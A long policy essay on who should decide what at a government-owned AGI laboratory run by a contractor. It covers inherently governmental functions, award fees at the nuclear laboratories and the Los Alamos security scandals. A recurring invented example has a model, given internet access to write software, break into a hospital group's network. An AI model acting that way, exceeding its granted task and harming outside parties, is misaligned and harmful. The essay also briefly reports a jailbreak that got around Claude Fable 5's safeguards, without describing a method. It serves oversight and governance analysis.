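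The operator could explain more about the incident than anyone else, but it might pay fairly little of the cost. Suppose investigating the incident and rebuilding the laboratory's systems costs $300 million. If those costs are allowable, the government pays them, and it would recover only a third by taking away the operator's entire fee for the year. Who compensates the hospitals and patients would depend on whether the government had promised to cover claims against the operator.

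The contracting officer is in the opposite position, with formal authority over the decision to inspect less but perhaps little understanding of the model. A clause requiring the officer's written approval before any model gets internet access would make it clear who was responsible for that decision. But an officer who couldn't evaluate the operator's safety case would probably approve it, and after an accident the operator could cite the approval in its defense.

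## Decisions that only government officials may make

Federal policy reserves some decisions, called inherently governmental functions, for government officials, and agencies may not contract them out. Examples include commanding troops and approving a contractor's fee. The policy would clearly cover some decisions about a government-owned AGI system, such as using it in combat. But the contractor operating the system could lawfully make other decisions that are at least as dangerous.

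### The definition

Congress defined inherently governmental functions in the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 (the FAIR Act), which requires agencies to list the work their employees do that private companies could do instead. A function is inherently governmental if it is "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. Such functions include using discretion to apply federal authority and making value judgments on the government's behalf.

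The definition covers carrying out federal law in ways that bind the United States, significantly affect the life, liberty or property of private persons, or exert ultimate control over federal property. That property can be intangible, so it would presumably include model weights. Congress excluded advice to officials and routine services such as building maintenance.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) used a slightly different definition in Circular A-76, its rules for comparing the cost of federal employees with that of private bidders. The 2003 definition covered only work that required "substantial" discretion, which made it easier to argue that contractors could do a particular job. In 2008 Congress told OMB to settle on a single definition.

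In 2011, OMB's Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP) issued *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions*. The Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of "Inherently Governmental Function" in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* (2014) notes that OFPP adopted the FAIR Act's definition of the term. OFPP also added two tests and a list of 24 examples. The Department of Energy (2011) sent the letter to its procurement directors three days after publication. OFPP originally addressed the letter to civilian agencies, but in February 2012 it corrected this to all executive departments and agencies, so the letter also applies to the Pentagon.

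The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, has a similar list and forbids agencies to use contracts for anything on it.

### The two tests

If a function is not on OFPP's list and no statute reserves it for officials, the agency applies two tests. A function that meets either one is inherently governmental.

The nature-of-the-function test covers any use of the sovereign powers of the United States, such as arresting a suspect, sentencing a criminal or representing the country in an intergovernmental body. The test applies regardless of how much discretion the person has. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP) acknowledged that this test might be of limited value.

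The exercise-of-discretion test is more useful for a laboratory. It covers decisions that commit the government to one course of action when others are available. A contractor may make such a decision if officials have already set the range of acceptable choices and oversee the contractor's work, giving final approval where necessary. Contractors may also decide which techniques to use, which research alternatives to explore within the contract, and how often to test. For example, an operator could choose between two experimental reactor fuels if the agency had approved both and could stop the work, but it could not decide that the United States should abandon the reactor.

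A contractor can also break the rule without formally deciding anything. OFPP warned against work so extensive, or so close to the agency's final product, that it effectively preempts the official's decision. Agencies therefore need enough qualified staff to evaluate the work independently, and should consider whether time pressure will prevent that evaluation. In OFPP's example, guarding a volatile, high-risk place may be inherently governmental if the responsible official can't anticipate what may happen there and so can't specify what the guards may do.

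### Work that contractors may do under closer supervision

Some work is "closely associated" with inherently governmental functions. For instance, a contractor may draft a regulation, but an official must decide what goes into it. Agencies must give special consideration to using their own employees for this work, and must supervise contractors more closely if they use them. Otherwise, contractors may gradually end up making the decisions themselves.

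A "critical" function is one an agency needs to carry out its mission and keep control of it. Contractors may perform critical functions if the agency has enough in-house expertise to understand the work, consider alternatives and oversee the contractor. The agency must also be able to continue the work if the contractor defaults, using its own staff, another contractor or both. Running an AGI laboratory would almost certainly be a critical function for the agency that owned it. The fallback requirement would be hard to meet because only a few companies could take over, and most would be the operator's competitors.

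About 30,000 people sent the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP) a form letter asking it to reserve two categories of work for federal employees: critical functions and functions closely associated with inherently governmental ones. OFPP refused, partly because the restriction could have stopped agencies from making full use of federally funded research and development centers. Staff at these centers may do both kinds of work, but they may not perform inherently governmental functions. The scientists at Los Alamos work under this rule, and a contractor's AI researchers would too.

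### What the 2025 rewrite changed

In 2025 the Federal Acquisition Regulatory (FAR) Council began a general rewrite of the federal purchasing regulation. It first published model text, which agencies had 30 days to adopt, according to the National Law Review. Formal rulemaking followed in June 2026 and included part 7, which contains the list of inherently governmental functions (FAR Council, 2026).

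The law firm Schwabe's *Part 7—Acquisition Planning* (2025) compares the old and new texts and shows that most of the changes to the list are stylistic. But the old text gave determining the "content and application of regulations" as an example of making agency policy, and the new text, *FAR Overhaul*, mentions only their application. OFPP's letter still mentions both.

The council also removed the section on A-76 competitions. This should make little difference, because Congress has blocked new competitions since 2008, as PolicyRisk's *Revolutionary Overhaul Part Deux Hits Federal Buying* (2026) notes. OFPP added combat to its own list in 2011 and planned to work with the council to change the regulation, but the council's 2025 rewrite still lists only the command of military forces.

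### Who can enforce the rule

Agencies mostly enforce the rule on themselves. Before an agency seeks bids, the agency head or a designated official must state in writing that none of the work is inherently governmental, and again if the description of the work changes. OMB can overrule the agency's classification. At an AGI laboratory, the first statement would come before anyone knew what the models could do. A new model ability would not by itself require another statement, although OFPP tells agencies to keep reviewing what their contractors do.

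Outsiders have few ways to object. OFPP states that its letter creates no right enforceable in court. Under the FAIR Act, companies and unions can challenge an agency's list of work that contractors could do, but the agency itself decides the challenge and any appeal. GAO hears some complaints from bidders. In 2006 it rejected a claim that armed escorts for cargo in Iraq would be doing an inherently governmental job.

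The usual obstacle in court is standing, the requirement that a plaintiff show a concrete injury that the court can remedy. The air traffic controllers' union spent more than a decade challenging the privatization of smaller control towers, and in 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that the union lacked standing. Someone who feared harm from an AGI system would probably find it even harder to establish standing. A company that wanted the operating contract could establish it more easily, but would have little reason to argue that no company may do the work.

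### The constitutional limit

The Constitution separately limits the government's power to delegate authority to private parties, and courts do hear challenges to such delegations. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set working hours for the whole industry. The Court objected that the law gave some companies power over competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs. Four years later, the Court upheld a revised coal law that let producers propose prices but allowed a federal commission to approve, reject or change them.

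Courts considered what counts as a private party in a case about Amtrak, the national passenger railroad. A 2008 law let Amtrak and a federal regulator jointly write performance standards that affected the freight railroads whose tracks Amtrak uses. An appeals court held that Congress had delegated regulatory power to a private company. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2015 because the government owned most of Amtrak's stock and controlled its board. The appeals court then struck down the arrangement because Amtrak had a commercial interest in the rules it was helping to write. In 2018 it upheld the standards after removing an arbitration clause that could have forced the regulator to accept Amtrak's position.

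*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. A private nonprofit estimates the fund's costs each quarter, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the estimates to set a charge on telecommunications companies. The proposed charge takes effect if the commission does nothing for 14 days. The challengers argued that the nonprofit was in practice setting the charge. The Supreme Court upheld the system 6–3 because the nonprofit worked under the commission's rules and the commission kept the power to decide.

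These cases would protect other companies from an AGI operator more than they would protect the public. If an operator could decide which of its competitors had access to a government model, the competitors could argue that this resembled *Carter Coal*. But most of an operator's decisions would concern the government's own property and research, and would not regulate anyone. Even when the limit applies, an agency can usually satisfy it by keeping the legal power to reject the operator's decisions.

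### The nuclear weapons laboratories

A contractor can have a lot of influence over a decision that officials formally make, as the nuclear laboratories show. The United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992, so it relies on experts to judge whether its weapons still work. Every year the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia assess the safety and reliability of the weapons their laboratories are responsible for, and consider whether a nuclear test is needed to resolve any problem. These directors work for the contractors that operate the laboratories. At Los Alamos, for example, the director is also the president of the company that holds the contract.

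President Clinton introduced the assessments in 1995, and Congress later required them by law. The secretaries of energy and defense can add comments to the directors' reports but must pass the reports to the president unchanged. Only the president can order the use of a nuclear weapon, and the government decides whether to resume testing.

Under the FAIR Act's definition, the directors are advising, which contractors may do. But this advice is unusually hard to reject. If all three directors reported that a warhead might fail, a president who disagreed would have to rely on people who knew less about it. OFPP says contractors must not preempt an official's decision, and such advice arguably comes close to doing so.

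Several checks make the arrangement easier to defend. Los Alamos and Livermore both design warheads, so they can review each other's work. Each lab's director must use "red teams", groups of experts who try to find faults in the assessment, and the military commander responsible for nuclear forces submits a separate assessment. The president also doesn't have to act on an assessment within hours. The official still makes the decision, with competing advice, and the person who assesses the weapon never decides whether to use it.

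### Training, rules of conduct and internal use

Neither OFPP's list nor the regulation's list mentions AI models, so an agency would have to apply the tests itself. At an AGI laboratory, the same contractor might both assess a model and decide what to do with it.

Starting a training run involves no sovereign power, and contractors already run reactors and experiments for the government. Under the discretion test, whether the contractor may decide to start a run depends on what officials have already approved. If the department has set a purpose, a budget and a maximum size, the contractor could choose the design and the starting date. If a run would use a third of the laboratory's annual budget and no official had approved it, starting it would commit the government to a course of action, so an official should decide.

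A training run that might produce dangerous and unpredictable abilities is harder to classify. It resembles OFPP's example of guards in a volatile place, because the official cannot predict the results well enough to say in advance what the operator may do. If the comparison holds, an official should decide whether the run goes ahead. But an operator can usually pause a training run and ask an official, whereas guards may have to act within seconds, so an agency could reasonably conclude that approval at several stages was enough.

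A model's rules of conduct describe what it should refuse to do and whose instructions take priority, and its developer trains it to follow them. Under OFPP's letter, contractors may draft policy but officials must decide its content. The model's rules would look very much like agency policy if agencies used it to help decide who receives benefits or visas, but more like a technical specification if it only helped physicists at the laboratory. An operator probably couldn't avoid the requirement that officials decide policy by pointing out that the rewritten regulation no longer mentions the content of regulations. The regulation's list is only a set of examples, and the FAIR Act still covers policies that bind the government.

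Even an attentive official might control only the text of the rules. The operator's staff choose the training examples and the tests of the model, which help determine what it does. Suppose an official approves a rule against helping with cyberattacks. The operator must still decide whether the model may scan a network for weak passwords, and whether it matters that the user claims to own the network. Preparing the training data could involve thousands of such decisions. Each looks like an ordinary technical choice, which contractors may make, but together they could amount to the policy. The tests for identifying decisions reserved to officials do not specify at what point an official would have to take over.

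The tests are least helpful for internal deployment. In the invented AGI laboratory, the operator gave a model internet access to help it write software, and the model broke into a hospital group's network. The decision to grant that access was probably not one that only an official could make. The department had set a goal and left the method to the operator, an official could have overruled the choice, and contractors normally choose software tools. The break-in affected the property of private persons, but the operator was not carrying out federal law when it deployed the model.

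Some members of the public proposed a "principal-agent" test, which would reserve functions for federal employees where contractor performance could create serious risks because the government would find it hard to keep control. OFPP declined to adopt it because it expected the test to identify much the same functions as the existing tests and thought it might confuse agencies. That may have been reasonable for the services agencies were buying in 2011. But the test would probably have covered internal deployment of AGI, where the risk comes mainly from the government's difficulty in controlling what the operator and the model do.

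### Access and the dispute over Claude Fable 5

Decisions about access are easier to classify if the government owns the weights. Only officials may exert ultimate control over federal property or decide what property to dispose of and on what terms. An official would have to decide whether to give the weights to an ally and whether to publish them. The operator could approve individual users within categories that officials had set, much as the regulation lets contractors sell government property within agreed price ranges. An official would also have to approve any export license that foreign users needed.

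On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two models the company owned, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The order included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mythos 5 had strong abilities in finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 was a public version of it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order cited national security authorities. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers, which it said was necessary to ensure compliance. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not itself require a general shutdown.

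Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. It understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but it had received only verbal evidence. After reviewing a demonstration, it argued that the technique revealed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It complied but objected to the recall of a model that had reached hundreds of millions of people. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing the risk as small, and officials may have had evidence they did not share.

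The government relied on export controls, the rules on giving sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this an escalation in the use of export controls against frontier models. These controls let officials restrict foreign access, but they are a poor substitute for deciding whether a model is safe to release. American users could also exploit the jailbreak if it was dangerous, and there was little reason to cut off foreigners if it was harmless.

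It also wasn't clear who should have made the broader decision. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites public reports that Amazon's cloud business had alerted officials to the problem. It infers that the Commerce Department, intelligence agencies and national security officials were probably involved, and concludes that they improvised. The restriction was temporary, and many of the details remain classified or disputed, but Anthropic's statement shows the accountability problem. Americans lost access because of a step the order did not expressly require. Anthropic attributed that step to the order, while officials could reply that they had restricted only foreigners.

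Government ownership would settle part of such a dispute, because the owner could restrict access to its own model without using export controls, but it would leave open which official decides. The Department of Energy might own the weights while the Commerce Department administered export controls and an intelligence agency held the evidence. If the operator employed foreign researchers, an order like the one in June could stop much of the laboratory's work.

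### Military use and shutdown

Military operations are the clearest case. Both lists include commanding forces, and OFPP's also includes combat, so an officer must decide whether to use a model in an attack. The operator's staff could maintain the model and explain its results.

The rule gives less guidance on how much an officer may leave to the model, because it separates federal employees from contractors and a model is neither. Suppose a model recommends 200 targets in an hour and an officer approves each one after a few seconds. A federal official has made every decision, but the operator's training choices may have had more influence on the results. OFPP's warning about time pressure applies, since the officer may be unable to evaluate the recommendations independently. But the warning is about contractors' work in general, and it sets no minimum time or level of understanding.

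Who may shut down a model depends partly on whether the shutdown is temporary. An operator should be able to stop a model in an emergency without waiting for an official's signature, and the discretion test allows this if officials have approved the procedure and can review the decision. Closing a system permanently would end a federal program or dispose of federal property, so an official would have to decide. A temporary stop falls between these cases if other agencies depend on the model for air traffic control or medical care, because even a few hours without it could harm people.

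An operator can also fail to shut a model down. If its engineers see a warning sign and judge it minor, the model keeps running, and there may be no record that anyone made a decision. A contract could require an official's approval to keep the model running after certain warnings, but the tests do not require such a term.

### When approval is only a signature

Reserving a decision for an official may achieve little if the official always has to accept the operator's judgment. OFPP anticipated this problem and wrote that an official's review cannot be a "rubber stamp", with the government completely dependent on the contractor's superior knowledge and unable to consider alternatives.

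Suppose the department must approve each large training run. The operator submits a 400-page safety assessment based on tests it designed itself, and only two federal employees can understand it. Each week of delay leaves billions of dollars' worth of chips idle. The approving official can legally refuse but would struggle to defend doing so. After *Consumers' Research*, courts would probably accept that the official had made the decision. OFPP's standard is more demanding, but outsiders can't enforce it.

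OFPP's main remedy is for agencies to employ enough people with the right expertise, or to take the work back if they can't keep control of it. But an agency that chose a contractor because it couldn't hire those people would be unable to supervise the contractor properly or do the work itself.

Defenders of contractor operation can reasonably argue that officials often make good decisions about things they don't fully understand when a second team can reach its own conclusion. A president cannot check the physics in a weapons assessment, but can compare the views of rival laboratories and red teams. An AGI agency could try to arrange similar reviews, but the only people able to check a new model might work for the operator's competitors, who could have their own reasons to call it unsafe.

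The objection is also weaker for decisions that depend mainly on political judgment. An official can decide whether an ally should have access to a model, or whether the army should use it, without knowing how to train one. But the official needs an accurate account of what the model can do, and much of that would still come from the operator.

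## Award fees and performance ratings

An agency that can't follow every decision an operator makes can still judge the results once a year and pay accordingly. NNSA does this through an award fee, the part of an operator's profit that depends on its performance rating. Ratings are usually high. A serious safety failure may cost an operator only a modest share of its fee unless officials depart from the usual formula.

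### Fixed fee, award fee and extra years

Operators also receive a fixed fee, which does not depend on the rating. In fiscal year 2024, Triad National Security, the operator of Los Alamos, could earn up to $52.9 million. *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination*, an NNSA letter to the Los Alamos field office (Robbins 2024), lists $25.1 million of this as fixed fee and $27.8 million as award fee. Triad scored 91%, so it lost $2.5 million of the award fee and kept 95% of the $52.9 million.

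An agency can also reward good ratings with extra contract years, known as award term. Triad's predecessor, Los Alamos National Security, could earn extra years, up to a total contract length of 20 years. Triad's contract instead has options that the government may choose to exercise. NNSA exercised five of them, extending the contract to October 2028. GovConWire reports that NNSA considered Triad's performance and current prices.

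### The yearly cycle

The cycle begins with an evaluation plan. NNSA (2024) and Triad signed the plan for fiscal year 2025 in September 2024, a few weeks before the year began. It gives the operator six goals and assigns each a share of the award fee: 35% for nuclear weapons work, 10% each for global nuclear security and for science, and 15% each for operations, construction and leadership.

NNSA gives the operator feedback twice a year. After the year ends on September 30, the operator submits a self-assessment, and its leaders may ask to meet the official who decides the fee. Field office and headquarters staff rate performance on each goal, using inspections, audits, the self-assessment, and the operator's contractor assurance system. The fee official then makes the final decision alone and does not need the operator's agreement.

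NNSA dated its 2025 reports December 12 and later published them with redactions. In NNSA's *National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025), most of the assessment of the laboratory's nuclear weapons work is redacted, so outsiders can't check whether the rating was fair.

The overall score is the average of the goal scores, weighted by each goal's share of the fee. Triad's 2025 scores, in the order of the goals above, were 90%, 93%, 98%, 85%, 75% and 93%. Its overall score was about 89%, which earned it roughly $25.2 million of a possible $28.5 million.

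### Rating bands and letter grades

Federal purchasing rules set five ratings and the share of the award fee each allows. NNSA also describes how an operator's accomplishments and problems should compare.

| Rating | Share of award fee | Balance of accomplishments and problems |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 91–100% | Accomplishments significantly outweigh very minor problems, if any |
| Very Good | 76–90% | Accomplishments greatly outweigh problems |
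| Good | 51–75% | Accomplishments slightly outweigh problems |
| Satisfactory | Up to 50% | Problems slightly outweigh accomplishments |
| Unsatisfactory | 0% | Problems significantly outweigh accomplishments |

An operator that only meets the contract's requirements should get no more than half of the award fee. But the difference between "significantly", "greatly" and "slightly" is a matter of judgment that can be worth millions of dollars.

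The Office of Science gives its laboratories letter grades, and a B+ means the operator met expectations. It combines the grades into one score for science and another for management and operations. The science score sets the percentage of the fee the operator can receive, and the operations score can then reduce that amount. For example, if good science earned 94% of the fee and weak operations cut that amount by a tenth, the operator would receive 84.6% of the fee. Poor operations can therefore take away money the operator earned through its research, whereas under NNSA's method they put only their own share of the fee at risk.

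### A zero for safety

Suppose the invented AGI laboratory uses NNSA's method, with a $100 million award-fee pool split 80% for the mission and 20% for safety. In the year its model breaks into the hospital group's network, the operator scores 92% on the mission and zero on safety. It still earns 92% of the $80 million for the mission, or $73.6 million. If it had also scored 92% on safety, it would have earned $92 million, so the zero cost it $18.4 million.

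That is very little for a large AI company. One of the largest frontier developers could plausibly have annual revenue of $52 billion, or $1 billion a week, so the lost fee would equal about three hours of revenue. This comparison somewhat understates the penalty, because a company keeps most of a fee as profit but spends much of its revenue on chips, power and staff. Even so, the operator could easily decide that finishing a model a month earlier was worth the risk of a bad safety score.

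Federal rules let an operator's good work in one area make up for failure in another. When the FAR Councils wrote the rules, they considered whether an operator that failed one criterion but did well on the others should lose its whole award fee. They thought that would be unfair and preferred to reduce the fee. This makes sense when the failure is a late delivery, but less sense when the failure could outweigh everything else the operator achieved.

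The Office of Science's method would allow a larger penalty, because a zero for operations would eliminate the entire fee. But the operations score covers matters such as business systems and maintenance as well as safety, so one terrible safety grade would probably reduce the fee without eliminating it.

NNSA's officials don't have to follow the arithmetic either. Under the Los Alamos plan, a significant safety or security event may limit the operator's overall rating, although a good response may count in the operator's favor. The $73.6 million is therefore what the operator would get if officials didn't use that discretion.

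The Department of Energy's standard contracts also include a clause that makes payment of the operator's fee, both fixed and award, conditional on safety and on the protection of classified information. The clause divides failures into three degrees. The most serious can cost the operator between 26% and 100% of its fee, the next 11% to 25%, and the least serious up to 10%. Officials consider mitigating factors, such as whether the operator found the problem itself and how much control it had over the cause.

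If the department treated the hospital break-in as the most serious kind of failure, the operator would keep at most $54.5 million of its $73.6 million, and perhaps nothing. But the clause was designed for hazards such as radiation exposure and leaked secrets, so the operator could argue that a model's attack on an outside computer network broke none of the safety requirements in its contract.

NASA's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) was more specific. A major breach of safety included an accident that killed someone, caused a mission to fail or did at least $1 million of property damage. If such a breach led to an unsatisfactory rating, NASA removed that period's fee from the total available at the end of the contract. A threshold like this leaves less to argue about, but it gives an operator a reason to dispute the size of the damage.

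### The Los Alamos waste drum

On February 14, 2014, a drum of radioactive waste from Los Alamos burst underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico. Workers at Los Alamos had packed the drum with wheat-based cat litter to absorb liquid. The litter reacted with nitrate salts in the waste, heated up and forced the drum open. Radioactive material reached the surface, and 22 workers at the repository received low doses. The repository took no new waste for nearly three years.

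NNSA paid Los Alamos National Security about $6 million of the roughly $63 million it could have earned for fiscal year 2014. NNSA also took back an extra contract year that the operator had already earned.

The drum case shows that the agency can cut a fee by far more than the usual formula would. In the invented case, a cut of the same proportion would leave the operator with about $10 million instead of $73.6 million. But the drum had done obvious damage, and its origin was easy to trace. Such a cut would be harder to justify for a near miss, or for a model whose dangerous behavior nobody had yet seen outside the laboratory.

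This penalty was unusually large, but recovery at the repository after the accident cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars, several times what it saved on the operator's fee.

### Ratings in 2024 and 2025

Recent ratings have been high and have changed little from year to year. The table shows only award fees and excludes fixed fees and separate construction fees.

| Site and fiscal year | Rating | Score | Award fee earned | Award fee available |
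|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 2024 | Excellent | 91% | $25.4 million | $27.8 million |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | Very Good | 89% | $25.2 million | $28.5 million |
| Livermore, 2024 | Excellent | 92% | $44.4 million | $48.1 million |
| Livermore, 2025 | Excellent | 91% | $46.6 million | $51.1 million |
| Y-12 and Pantex, 2024 | Excellent | 92% | $110.2 million | $119.6 million |

The 2024 figures for Livermore come from Robbins's letter to its field office. The 2025 dollar figures are estimates from *What NNSA’s FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore*, a critical account by the local advocacy group Tri-Valley CAREs, but the 91% score comes from NNSA's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025). In 2024, one company ran both Pantex and Y-12, a uranium plant in Tennessee, so Robbins's letter on that contract gives a combined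 award fee. In 2025, the operators of Sandia and Y-12 each earned an Excellent rating and a score of 92%.

Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025* covers eight operators, six rated Excellent and two Very Good. Nearly all the scores fall between 89% and 92%, so they do little to distinguish one operator from another. The operators may all be good at their jobs. Livermore's, for instance, brought the world's most powerful supercomputer into service and set a record for energy from a fusion experiment.

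The written evaluations are more critical than the scores. NNSA's *Triad National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) praises the laboratory for producing its first certified plutonium core for a new warhead almost three months early. It also describes electrical shocks, repeated contamination problems and a large number of safety incidents across the site, and finds Triad's safety programs sound as written but inconsistently applied in daily work. Triad still scored 85% on the operations goal, which includes safety.

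Triad was already struggling to plan hazardous work, isolate energy sources and prevent vehicle accidents, according to the previous year's evaluation (Department of Energy, 2025). NNSA listed the same three problems again in 2025. The operations score rose from 83% to 85%, though the two scores aren't fully comparable because NNSA had moved construction into a separate goal.

Safety also counts for fairly little in the formula. The operations goal carries 15% of the award fee and has seven objectives, one of which covers safety along with environmental protection, quality and waste management. If the seven objectives counted equally, this one would be worth about $610,000 a year. The amount at stake could be higher, because NNSA does not fix weights for individual objectives and also expects operators to do their mission work safely. But the operator can't know in advance how much a safety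 problem will cost it.

According to Defense Daily's *GAO Finds That Los Alamos Safety Culture 'Needs Improvement,' According To NNSA*, GAO reported that Los Alamos became somewhat safer after Triad took over in 2018, but that NNSA still saw room for improvement. So an operator can score in the high 80s or low 90s despite safety problems that NNSA itself recognizes. Y-12's operator also had good ratings before protesters broke into the site in 2012.

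In a 2019 report, GAO concluded that the department's performance evaluations contained less information about operators' costs than about their technical work, and often too little to judge whether the government was getting good value. This matters because the government reimburses those costs, and an operator that delivers excellent science at twice the necessary price can look very successful if evaluators concentrate on the science.

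For 2025, Triad received a Good rating for construction at Los Alamos and 75% of the fee for that goal. Under the federal definition, a Good rating means that the operator met overall requirements for cost, schedule and technical performance. But NNSA found that many of Triad's high-priority projects were late and over budget, and that its response sometimes lacked urgency.

### Milestones instead of judgment

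Paying for specific results is one way to make ratings less generous, because a missed milestone is harder to excuse than a problem that officials can weigh against other accomplishments. In 2025, the operator of the Savannah River Site in South Carolina earned only about $13 million of a possible $32 million in milestone-based fees, despite an overall rating of Very Good.

Milestones also have a weakness, which is that an operator can earn its full schedule fee on a project that has gone over budget. This happened with Y-12's new uranium processing facility, which accounts for most of the cost overruns that GAO found at NNSA's major projects. NNSA's *Consolidated Nuclear Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) lists an available fee of $21 million for managing the project. Of that, $14.3 million depended on meeting schedule targets, and the operator earned all of it.

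The operator may well have deserved the fee for that year, because it made the expected completion date six months earlier and spent less of its reserve than planned. But milestones measure progress against the current plan. If an agency revises the plan after years of delay, the operator can earn a full fee on a project far behind its original schedule.

### Effort goes where the money is

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why paying for measurable results can make other work worse. They considered an agent with two tasks, one easy to measure and one hard to measure. A bonus for the first makes the agent work harder on it, but also discourages work on the second, because the agent could spend that time earning the bonus.

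In a simple version of their model, the principal pays the agent

*w = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂*

where *a* is a fixed payment, *x₁* and *x₂* are the measured results of the two tasks, and *b₁* and *b₂* are the bonuses per unit of each. Suppose an hour of work adds one unit to either result on average, and the agent cares only about the total number of hours worked. The agent will then divide time between the tasks only if *b₁* and *b₂* are equal. If *b₁* is even slightly larger, the agent spends every hour on the first task.

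The principal could raise *b₂*, but if *x₂* depends heavily on luck, a large *b₂* makes the agent's pay depend on luck too, and a cautious agent will want extra money to accept that risk. The principal may do better to lower *b₁* and pay a mostly fixed amount, provided the agent will do a reasonable job without a bonus. The principal could also give the two tasks to different agents, so that neither has to neglect one task for the other.

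An AGI laboratory might have to complete a training run by a certain date and also look for dangerous behavior in the model. Anyone can check whether the run finished on time. But if the safety team reports no dangerous behavior, the model may be safe or the team may not have looked hard enough. A bonus for finding problems would reward the team for reporting trivial ones, and the team could earn a bonus for finding none by not looking.

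In the 2024 evaluation at Los Alamos, officials found that Triad had put progress and schedule ahead of design quality and compliance with building codes on some projects, which created unnecessary risk. Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict this, but the fee may not have been the cause. Congress and the military were also pressing Los Alamos to produce plutonium cores, and its managers might have made the same choices for a fixed payment.

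The model also fits award fees less well than it fits formula-based bonuses. Officials can reduce an award fee if the operator neglects something nobody thought to measure, which should discourage such neglect. But they can do this only if they find out about it.

### Reputation and renewal

Defenders of contractor operation can reply that the annual fee was never the main reason to do good work. DuPont built and ran the Hanford works for a one-dollar fee. A university may run a laboratory for prestige and access to research. A company such as Battelle, which helps run seven national laboratories, has to consider how a failure at one would affect its chances of keeping the others.

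The value of renewal supports this reply. At the 2024 rate, Triad's five option years are worth about $250 million in fees, while ten percentage points on its 2025 rating were worth $2.8 million. An operator that cared only about money should therefore worry much more about keeping the contract than about any one year's rating. Los Alamos National Security lost its contract eight years before the contract's maximum term would have ended.

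But the agency partly bases renewal on the same ratings, so a generous rating weakens both incentives. Renewal can also depend on the agency's convenience. NNSA extended the Livermore contract without competition to spread out the bidding for its sites, and it counted the extension among the operator's leadership accomplishments for 2025.

An AI company might care more or less about its reputation than the present operators do. A scandal at a government laboratory could drive away the company's commercial customers, a risk that a university consortium mostly doesn't face. But if the company learned how to build better models of its own by running the laboratory, it might accept a poor rating, or even the loss of the contract, to get ahead of its competitors.

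## Security failures at Los Alamos, 1999 to 2007

The University of California ran Los Alamos from 1943 until June 2006. The Department of Energy wrote the security rules, and the university's contract required it to follow them. Four security scandals between 1999 and 2006 tested this division of duties. In one, nothing had gone missing. In two others, someone copied secret files and left the originals in place, as a thief would when stealing a model's weights.

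### Wen Ho Lee and the weapons codes

In March 1999 the university dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist whom the FBI suspected of passing warhead secrets to China. Investigators then searched his office computer and found that he had copied weapons codes, the programs that simulate how a nuclear weapon explodes, from the laboratory's classified network to an unclassified one and then onto portable tapes. He had done most of the copying in 1993 and 1994. Investigators never recovered some of the tapes.

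Lee had a duty not to move the files, but the university also had a duty to run a network that would prevent or at least detect such a move, and the department was supposed to check that it did. *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (1999), a report by a panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board under former senator Warren Rudman, describes a 1986 warning from department inspectors that an authorized user at a weapons laboratory could secretly relabel a classified file and move it to the open part of the computer system. Lee was still able to use this weakness seven years after the warning.

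Lee bore most of the consequences. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts in December 1999, and he spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. They never charged him with espionage, and their case weakened when an FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling national defense information and went free. The judge, James Parker, apologized for the conditions of Lee's detention. Parker said the executive branch had led him astray when he denied bail, and its top officials had "embarrassed our entire nation". Lee was born in Taiwan, and his supporters argued that investigators had singled him out because of his ethnicity.

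Lee admitted the copying, and Parker's criticism doesn't excuse it. But the government treated one employee very harshly over a weakness that its own inspectors had described in 1986, and jailing him did nothing to fix it.

### The Rudman report's diagnosis

President Clinton asked for the Rudman report ten days after Lee's dismissal. The panel had 90 days and interviewed more than 100 witnesses. It blamed the laboratories' scientists for arrogance about security, but it criticized the department at least as harshly, calling it incapable of reforming itself.

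The panel complained mainly that nobody could say who was in charge. When it asked senior officials whom they reported to, they always answered, "It depends." Until early 1999, Sandia had answered to nine different security organizations in the department. The department had also had nine secretaries in 22 years, so officials who disliked a reform could wait for the secretary to leave.

Penalties were another weakness. The panel cited a 1998 review which found that the department had no adequate way to reward or punish an operator for its daily security work, short of ending the contract. If ending the contract is the only penalty, a department that needs the laboratory open will usually do nothing.

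The laboratory culture the panel describes is a version of the principal-agent problem. Administrators who only vaguely understand a project can't easily tell which rules burden it unreasonably. Researchers know this and may conclude that they should decide for themselves which rules matter.

The department's own audits found that 2,750 of 3,000 unclassified terminals at one site had been connected to a classified network for 31 months. At another, officials took 35 months to write a work order for a new lock at a building that held sensitive nuclear information. Meanwhile, Los Alamos owned more than four firearms for each armed guard. The laboratories kept intruders out well but were much worse at controlling what authorized people did with computers.

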